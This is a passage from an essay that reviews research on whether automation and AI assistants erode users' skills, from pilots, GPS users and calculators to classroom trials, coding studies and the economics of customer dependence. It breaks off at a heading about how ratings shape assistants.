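A large seller could come close to settling the question with an experiment. It would randomly choose half of the subscribers who have used its assistant for at least a year and give them a tool that moves their full history and settings to an equally good rival. It would then raise the monthly price by $5 for half of those with the tool and half of those without it, while its computing costs and the rival's price stayed the same.

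If the price rise drove away many more of the people who had the tool for taking their history with them than of those who didn't, fear of losing that history was keeping people without the tool from leaving. If most people left with or without the tool, the seller would have little power to profit from their dependence. If almost everyone in both groups stayed, the reason might be habit, attachment or inattention, and the seller could charge more whether or not people could take their history with them. The researchers should also record whether the people who leave go to the rival or back to working alone.

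## What earlier automation did to human skill

Customers can go back to working without an AI assistant only if they still know how. Autopilots, satellite navigation, calculators and computerized factory machines all took over work that people used to do themselves. Researchers have had decades to study the effect on people's skills, but few studies tested the same people before and after they came to rely on a tool, and some of the best known are very small.

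### Why an automated plant may need better operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant takes away the easy parts of the operator's job and can make the hard parts harder. Once a computer runs the plant, the operator mostly watches, and takes over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing above and below the target. A sense of timing fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a few years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. They also take over when the plant is already malfunctioning and they need more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, they may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own control is causing it.

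Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Watching doesn't replace practice, and even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

Bainbridge also distinguished losing a skill from never acquiring it. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of the time, which were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have the chance to learn those skills.

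The better the automation, the less often operators have to step in, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training. The plant's owner pays for that training, not the company that sold the control system. An owner who skips it saves money until the system fails. The seller gains from the operators' lost skill only if the owner might otherwise have gone back to manual control. Operators at one plant tried to stay in practice by switching to manual control on the night shift when no managers were there.

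The paper makes its argument with examples and has no measurements of operators losing skill over time. But the argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Pilots are good test subjects because they must still be able to fly without automation after years of using it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation switched on, assisted by a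 copilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

Their hand-flying was mostly fine. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make). Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble holding their speed in a missed approach, when a pilot gives up on landing and climbs away. They missed 2 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and 12 without it.

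The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues had them find their way with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and none of them had practiced doing this recently.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
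| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |

The first two rows suggest that the pilots remembered how to work the old equipment. They made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them. Four of them failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

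The researchers also secretly turned off the failure warnings and faked three instrument failures. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't work out what it was. Three-quarters of them followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practiced puzzling failures in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

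Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, which people remember once they have learned them well. Thinking skills need more upkeep. In the study, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow along mentally while the computer navigates. That may be right, but some pilots may simply be less attentive and would have made more errors in any cockpit.

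The study's main weakness is that it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they got used to automation and there was no comparison group who had flown without it. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did have a baseline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying, and tested them again after four months. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures had not. The two studies had similar results, although four months without flying is different from years of flying with a computer.

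An aircraft manufacturer probably wouldn't profit from pilots who navigate badly. Even an airline with excellent pilots won't replace its fleet with planes that lack flight computers, so pilots' skill does little to limit what the manufacturer can charge. The airline has to pay for refresher training, and if it cuts back, it saves money but takes on the risk that its pilots' skills will decline.

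### Drivers who follow GPS

Satellite navigation is closer to an AI assistant, because drivers chose it and nobody checks whether they can still manage without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes. In one maze, 12 paths appeared in pairs, and the drivers had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. The experimenters then changed the pairs, so that a driver who had memorized a left turn at the pyramids would go wrong, while one who knew where the path lay among the landmarks would still find it.

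People who had spent more hours using GPS tended to do slightly worse on some measures. The correlation between GPS hours and performance on the first try at the re-paired paths was −0.22, which would account for about 5% of the differences between drivers. GPS hours had no clear link to how quickly they learned either maze.

The researchers later invited everyone back, and 13 people returned about three years after the first test. The researchers compared each person's GPS use between the two tests with the change in their scores. In the table, brackets mark correlations whose confidence interval included zero.

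| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first try | −0.22 | (0.05) |
| Re-paired paths, second try | (−0.08) | −0.68 |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | (−0.57) |

The follow-up correlations look large, but large correlations can easily arise by chance among 13 people. The results for the re-paired paths also differed, with GPS use associated with a worse first try in the full group and a worse second try in the follow-up. Dahmani and Bohbot regard the second try as partly a test of whether people learn from their mistakes, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other, but the difference doesn't inspire confidence. The map-drawing results are more consistent.

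People who are bad at finding their way may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But the ratings can't rule out that explanation, because they were a poor guide to performance in the mazes, and people who rated themselves higher did worse on the re-paired paths. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that both explanations could be true. Unsure navigators could rely on GPS, get less practice and become even less sure.

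In a much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), people who relied more on GPS did not take significantly longer routes in a mobile navigation game. About 820 American adults studied a map, then steered a boat to a series of goals. The study measured their reliance on GPS with six of the seven questions from Dahmani and Bohbot's scale.

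In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues combined results from 18 studies. People who used GPS more tended to know their environment less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use had no clear correlation with how well people found their way (0.07, with a range of uncertainty from −0.28 to 0.41). They judged that 69% of the studies they reviewed had a moderate or high risk of bias.

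Some studies tested what people remembered of a place they had just crossed using GPS. A visitor who follows spoken directions through Lisbon and can't draw the route afterward has failed to learn that route, but may be as able as ever to learn the next one from a paper map. The evidence that GPS stops people from learning particular places is mixed, but it is better than the evidence that GPS takes away their ability to navigate.

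A company with a navigation app might gain a little when drivers lose navigation skill, since a driver who gets lost easily will open the app more often. But Topete and colleagues found that people most often used GPS for things like time and traffic estimates. A taxi driver who knows every street would want those too, so frequent use isn't good evidence of dependence.

### Calculators in schools

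People who think the worry about AI is overblown often cite calculators, and the evidence mostly supports them. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports on American schoolchildren, which gave 529 effects on achievement and attitude. When tested without calculators, students who had used them alongside ordinary lessons did better at pencil-and-paper exercises and problem solving than students who hadn't.

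The exception was fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use at that age seemed to harm basic skills. This may be because many children are still learning to multiply and divide on paper, and the calculator does the arithmetic the lesson is meant to teach. Hembree and Donald Dessart, who had supervised the dissertation, brought these findings to a wider audience in a 1986 article.

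Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that students' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When they were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm. *Calculator Use*, a brief from the American mathematics teachers' association NCTM, covers nearly 200 studies and also found no harm to skills.

These students had teachers, though, and the studies don't show what happens to a child left alone with a calculator. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, which is based on a British evidence review, says calculators help if pupils also learn mental methods. According to Schools Week, the review advised against daily use in primary school but favored frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school.

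A calculator also leaves much of the thinking to the student. If 130 students are going on a trip and each bus holds 48, the student has to decide to divide and then recognize that 2.7 buses means ordering three. A chatbot can do all of these steps, including the arithmetic, from a photograph of the page. The calculator studies are therefore better evidence about tools that take over arithmetic than about tools that take over the whole problem.

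Calculator makers had good reason to care about learning. Texas Instruments' *Learning Gains from Teaching with Graphing Calculators* advertises average gains of 14% to 50% when teachers use the right techniques. Its evidence includes a 54-study meta-analysis from Virginia Commonwealth University, where Ellington worked. The company earns money when it sells a calculator, so it doesn't profit from heavier use. It needs teachers to recommend the product, and they would be reluctant to recommend something that made their students worse at math. It also gains whenever a course requires a calculator, even if no student becomes less able.

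### Software that reads medical images

Long before chatbots, radiologists had software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In a 2015 study, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared American mammograms read with and without this computer-aided detection. Across more than 320,000 women and 271 radiologists, the software did not improve accuracy overall. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it.

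These radiologists did better unaided, so they evidently still had the skill rather than having lost it to deskilling. They may have searched less carefully when the software was on, or trusted it when it marked nothing. In earlier British experiments by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, readers using the software missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without it, which supports this explanation. The mammogram study wasn't randomized, so the comparison could also reflect differences between the clinics or the patients. A more recent study of colonoscopy looked for deskilling directly, in doctors working without a tool they had grown used to.

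Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid clinics extra for each mammogram read with computer-aided detection software, and Lehman and colleagues put the national cost of the technology at more than $400 million a year. The extra payment gave clinics a reason to buy the software whether or not it helped, which gave its makers a reason to sell it. Both could make money without radiologists losing skill, as long as the insurer paid for use instead of results.

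### When the employer wants less skill

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers often want work to require less skill. In his account, managers separate planning the work from doing it. A machinist who decides how to cut each part is hard to replace and largely sets the pace of the work. If an office plans every cut and the worker only loads the machine, the employer can hire someone cheaper and control the pace.

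Numerically controlled machine tools cut metal by following coded instructions, at first on punched tape. A programmer could write those instructions far from the factory floor. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred this system to one that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, partly because it moved control of the work to the office.

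But firms with much the same machines differed in who wrote the programs. Gert Hartmann, Ian Nicholas and colleagues (1983) compared British and West German firms that used computerized machine tools. German firms more often let operators do some of the programming, while British firms tended to give it to separate planning staff. This left the German operators with more skilled jobs than the British ones, which counts against the idea that the tool itself takes the skill away. Braverman could still be right about what some employers want.

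Economists have also found that computers raised the demand for many skills. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) studied American jobs from 1960 to 1998 and found that computerization was associated with less routine work and more problem-solving and communication. Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw (2007) found that American valve makers wanted machine operators with more skill after adopting new computerized equipment.

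These studies track jobs, though, rather than the people who held them. Suppose a factory replaces ten machinists with two programmers and four people who load the machines. The programmers may need more skill than the machinists did and the loaders less, but the machinists who left aren't counted in either group. Industrialization may have followed a similar pattern. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, cites Brugger and Gehrke for the claim that it deskilled large parts of the workforce while raising demand for a smaller number of highly skilled workers.

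If Braverman is right, employers profit from workers' lost skill through lower wages and tighter control. A toolmaker can charge more for a machine that saves wages, so it has a reason to design one that needs less skill. This motive differs from wanting the customer to be dependent, because the toolmaker is helping its customer, the employer, at the workers' expense. A factory with no machinists left might find it harder to do without machine tools, but it could still buy them from another company.

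An AI company that sells to businesses is in a similar position. If an employer wants junior staff to produce finished reports without learning to write them, an assistant that lets them do so serves the paying customer well, even though the staff lose out.

### Accountants who found out too late

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes a case of deskilling similar to what people fear from AI. Staff at an accounting firm had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it properly.

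The study explains this as a loop. The software worked, so people relied on it and grew complacent. They watched what it was doing less closely, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. As their skill faded, they had to rely on the software even more. The managers were complacent too, and as long as the accounts came out right, neither they nor the staff had much reason to notice the loss of skill.

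This account covers one firm and relies largely on what people there said afterward. The researchers didn't have test scores from before the software arrived, or a similar firm without it for comparison. Some accountants may never have known the work well, and staff turnover could have removed some of the knowledge. The case is still good evidence that a whole department can lose a skill without anyone realizing, which none of the studies of pilots or drivers could show.

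It also reveals a gap in the argument that dependence is profitable. In the earlier example, a sole seller could charge 60 instead of 20 once a user's unaided work had fallen from 80 to 40. But a firm that doesn't know its staff have lost the skill will still think it can get 80 without the software, and will refuse to pay more than 20. Customers' beliefs about what they can do alone limit the price, so deskilling gives the seller little extra pricing power until customers notice it. Here the firm discovered the loss when it gave up the software. A seller could gain a lot at that point if the firm came back in a hurry.

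The employer benefited for a while because the accounts took less effort, but it later suffered from the accountants' loss of skill. Nothing in the case suggests that the software's maker wanted the accountants to forget anything.

### What decides whether a skill survives

Practice is the most obvious protection against skill loss, but the amount people need depends on which skill it is. After years of little hand-flying, the pilots could still hold a course but couldn't reliably keep track of a route, so rules that only require more manual flying might not fix the bigger problem. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or using simulators if that wasn't possible. Practice for thinking skills also has to include unfamiliar problems, which a fixed drill can't provide.

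It matters more, I would guess from these cases being so uneven, which part of the work the tool takes over.

A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to set up the problem. The flight computer and the accounting software took over the work that required people to understand what was going on. An AI assistant can work either way. An office worker who decides which sales to add up and gets only the syntax from the assistant keeps the more useful half of the skill, but one who pastes in the boss's email and copies out the result may keep neither half.

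People also keep skills better if they learned them properly before the tool arrived. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes pilots had first mastered it, and might not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. The fourth-grade result fits this pattern, but it is one exception among many grades and could have another cause. On this evidence, a trainee who uses an assistant from the first day is at greater risk of ending up with weak skills than an accountant with ten years' experience.

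Testing people without the tool shows who has lost a skill while there is still time to relearn it, though testing alone doesn't preserve the skill. Testing also changes what sellers compete on. Schools test students, so Texas Instruments advertises learning gains. The accounting firm apparently checked only the accounts, so a software company would have gained nothing by helping the firm's staff keep their skills. Most buyers of AI assistants likewise check only finished work.

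## What AI assistants do to their users' skill

Employers who buy AI assistants rarely check how well their staff work without them, but researchers have started to. In a typical experiment, one group practices with an assistant and another practices without it, and then both take a test without AI. In some experiments, the people who had practiced with the assistant did worse on the test than those who hadn't. In others, they kept part of what they had gained from it.

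Researchers usually measure the differences in standard deviations (SD), which show how far scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), had Turkish high school students practice math with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. All the students then took an exam without help. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the trial had roughly 1,000 students, and those who used ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI but 17% worse on the exam.

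Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the 17% loss at 0.19 SD, or about 5 marks out of 100. The percentage makes the loss sound larger than it was because the control group got only about a third of the marks.

Students who practiced with hints did about as well on the exam as the control group (−0.01 SD), although their practice scores were more than twice as high. The hints prevented the harm, but students learned no more than they would have by studying without AI. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have looked very successful.

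The two versions also differed in accuracy. The hint version's instructions included the right answers, while ordinary GPT-4 often got the problems wrong, so some students may have learned its mistakes. Current models would rarely make those mistakes, but more reliable answers are also more tempting to copy.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

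The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD, which the paper gives as 17%. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, so the control group had more practice at fixing errors.

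Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
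| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Asking the assistant about concepts took only two or three minutes longer than having it do everything. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so a curious programmer might ask more questions and also learn more with any tool. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

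The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio. Someone who needed the library for a project next month might have used the assistant differently, though a junior programmer with a deadline is under similar pressure to work fast.

Shen did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher, and Anthropic published its own summary of the results. A company trying to hide the effect would probably not have done that, but publishing a finding is easier than changing a product.

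### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments in which people solved problems with or without GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". Those using it then lost access without warning for the last three problems. The table shows how people did on those three.

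| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, because those who were bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. In the improved version, everyone took a short test before the AI group got the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

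Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the improved version what they had used it for. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

These results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't, because people who chose different approaches probably differed from the start, in ways that three easy questions didn't detect. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked alone.

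The skipping is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues see it as a loss of persistence, which they think matters for long-term learning. But participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The students and programmers were learning something new or practicing briefly, so their results are weak evidence about whether experts lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the tool, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

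Before doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when they worked without the tool, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. If AI caused the whole difference, they would have missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed. A group of similar clinics that never got the tool would have helped to rule out these explanations. The comparison also covered only 19 doctors, so a bad few months for several of them could account for part of the drop.

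Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the tool to mark a growth and searched less carefully without it, as some mammogram readers seem to have done. A few weeks of working without AI might have restored their old habits, but the study didn't follow them for that long.

### People who kept some of the benefit

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that using AI could make people better at working without it. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved the most.

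When the software went down, agents who had used it for some time still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests they had learned from the suggestions, since agents who had only copied them should have returned to their earlier speed.

The assistant had been trained on the company's own conversations and favored the habits of its best agents, so each suggestion also showed how a better colleague would reply. But performance during an outage is a limited test of skill. Support agents see many of the same problems every day, and remembering a good phrase may be enough to speed up a routine reply. The study doesn't show that they got better at unfamiliar problems.

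This kind of learning can both help and hurt the seller. A customer whose agents have learned the best replies could cancel and keep part of the benefit.

Examples also seem to have helped people learn to write cover letters. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues found that people who practiced with AI put in less effort than people who practiced alone, but later wrote better letters by themselves. People who only saw an AI-written example, without being able to edit it, improved about as much. This suggests that people learned mostly from reading a good letter. Reading examples may work less well for something like algebra, where a student can read a correct solution and still be unable to solve the next problem.

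Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On a test immediately afterward, those who could use AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56%. A week later they were still 4 points ahead, and the essays they wrote without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better.

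These results are promising but tentative. The differences a week later narrowly miss statistical significance. Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules on the immediate test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the later session.

Most students in both groups also used nearly all the available time, so those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many would have finished early and done something else.

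*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that adults who had just used AI for a work task did no worse than others once they no longer had it, and those with less education did slightly better. But the follow-up questions came right after the task and were about the same problem, so they tested what people remembered more than general skill. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Autor and others in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize what made a draft good.

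### Trials that lasted weeks, and students followed for years

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomized trials in which students practiced with or without AI and then took a test unaided. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish result is therefore unusual. However, the average covers very different products, and several of the trials with the largest gains had fewer than 200 students.

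A few of these trials ran for weeks in real schools. Google's LearnLM team worked with 48 math classes in Sierra Leone, half of which used a teaching version of Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students in those classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI. In Nigeria, 759 secondary students took part in a trial of teacher-guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot, and those who attended gained 0.24 SD. Part of that gain may come from the extra English practice. Both trials also had a teacher in the room, which students don't have when they do homework alone.

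Simply giving students a chatbot can have much less effect. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes a free online coding class that offered GPT-4 to 3,581 of its 5,831 active students. Only 14% of the students offered it tried it before the midterm. The offer reduced overall engagement with the course, but the students who used GPT-4 did better on the exam. The exam was optional, so the comparison may partly reflect who chose to take it.

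Other summaries of the research are harder to use because they include tests that students took with AI, and a higher score on such a test doesn't show that a student learned more. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses and found a gain of 0.14 SD, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47, but some of those students still had AI during the test. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of an analysis of 69 studies that reported a very large gain of 0.7 SD.

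A study that ran for years instead of weeks found large learning losses. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. When students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on the high school entrance exam and 24% on the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

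About 80% of the AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks, which suggests that AI did it for them. Strömberg and colleagues found that the learning losses were concentrated in this group. AI users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little. This could explain why the Middlebury students, who had a fixed amount of time, did so much better.

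The study was observational, however. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, students reported their own AI use, and the share using it rose from almost nothing to about 80% over the period. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores between students who had started using AI and those who hadn't. This accounts for lasting differences between students, such as ability, but not for a student who loses interest in school, starts using AI to get rid of homework, and would have done worse on exams anyway. By the end, the students who still didn't use AI were also a small and possibly unusual group.

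*Faster Completion, Less Learning* reached a similar conclusion using nearly three years of data from a commercial learning platform. After ChatGPT arrived, students spent less time on math problems and learned less from them. The study compared problems that were easy to hand to a chatbot with ones that weren't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. These comparisons make a general decline in motivation a less likely explanation, though the study wasn't a randomized trial.

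### Why an hour is too short to show deskilling

An adult who learned fractions at school can't have forgotten them in 15 minutes. The AI users in Liu and colleagues' experiments had less practice that day and perhaps less patience, either of which could lower their scores for a while. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

Gains and losses can both fade quickly. At Middlebury, only about half of the test gain remained after a week. If the Turkish students had taken another exam a month later, the difference between the groups might have grown as new lessons built on the old ones, or it might have disappeared.

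A test right after using AI may also capture a temporary change in how people work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research in which people fact-checked claims with AI help over several weeks. Their accuracy before getting help in each session didn't measurably improve, while their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI got worse over the weeks. Testing them at only one of those points would have missed one of these results.

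Small experiments also tend to overstate the effects they detect. A trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations (SD). With 26 programmers in each group, Shen and Tamkin could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.3 SD, they would have got a significant result only if chance had nearly doubled the measured effect. The harm to learning may well be real but smaller than 0.74 SD.

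Short experiments could also understate the harm. Most participants used a chatbot, so they had to ask it questions and copy its answers. Newer coding agents can do a whole day's work from a single request, and a programmer who uses one for three years will miss far more practice than anyone in a 35-minute trial.

None of these experiments measured how quickly people regain lost skills. If an accountant can relearn spreadsheet formulas in an afternoon, forgetting them gives a seller almost no power over the accountant, even if they do badly on a surprise test. In Lambiotte's model, too, the speed of relearning helped determine whether a group could give up AI.

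### Asking other people instead

Someone without an AI assistant can also ask other people for help, such as colleagues. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether AI was replacing other people. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

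Over the two weeks, people without AI reported more contact with others in person than the control group did (0.18 SD) and slightly less loneliness (0.10 SD). When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. More may have done so without mentioning it. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the group without AI could use it again.

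The experiment did not test skill. The two groups reported working similar hours, but that doesn't show whether their work was equally good. After two weeks of using AI again, those who had given it up for longer felt more competent, though they may not have been.

The results probably don't apply to the most dependent users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 26% of the control group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, and nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

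Some people quickly went back to asking others, which is an encouraging sign about dependence. Their friends and colleagues were still available and willing to help. Asking others might work less well in an office where everyone has relied on AI for years and the colleague who used to know the answer has forgotten it too.

### What seems to matter, and how to find out

People seem to lose the most skill when the assistant does the part of the work they needed to practice, and to gain skill when it explains something or shows them a good example. The strongest evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI, so the keenest learners couldn't skew the results by choosing to get hints.

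Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four of them, including the Turkish one, steering students toward learning improved their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest gain came from a study of just 95 engineering students. In the fifth, a tutor that gave step-by-step help taught programming students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice on how to learn with AI made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their scores.

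Making people wait for AI help isn't always better for learning. In a Berlin experiment with 334 university students, those who could use an AI tutor from the start gained 0.34 SD on an economics exam. Those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained 0.13 SD, which could have been chance. The tutor worked from the textbook, so asking it questions may have been a good way to study.

All of this concerns people who are learning. A large employer could run a year-long trial to find out whether experts lose skills they already have. It would randomly assign accountants to work without AI, with an ordinary assistant, or with one that asks them to attempt each task first. Each group would need about 400 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and more if the employer had to assign whole teams together. Half the accountants should be new hires and half should have at least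 five years' experience, although comparing the two would take a larger trial.

Everyone would take an unaided test at the start, after six months and after a year, with new problems each time and a bonus for doing well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports pilot studies in which students did much better on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams differed in so many other ways that the gap couldn't be attributed to AI. The accountants' tests should therefore look like their ordinary work.

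At the end of the year, the employer would take the assistants away for a month and test everyone again. If experienced accountants who had used the ordinary assistant fell behind and stayed behind, that would be good evidence of lasting deskilling. If they caught up within the month, they had probably just been out of practice. New hires who were still behind would more likely never have learned the skill.

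The employer could also ask each manager, before and after that month, how much they would pay to get the assistant back. If managers would pay more to get it back for the teams that had lost the most skill, the seller could profit from that loss. Few companies would want to keep AI from hundreds of accountants for a year, but a company already introducing it gradually could choose at random which offices got it last.

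## Whether developers design their products for dependence

Turkish students who practiced with answers from GPT-4 did worse on a later exam than students who got hints from it. Developers largely decide which kind of help an assistant gives by default. They might favor finished answers to keep users dependent, because such answers happen to score well on measures like user ratings, or because users ask for them. For general assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, there is good evidence that such measures and user demand both influence this choice, but much less evidence that anyone planned to make users dependent.

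### How ratings shape an assistant

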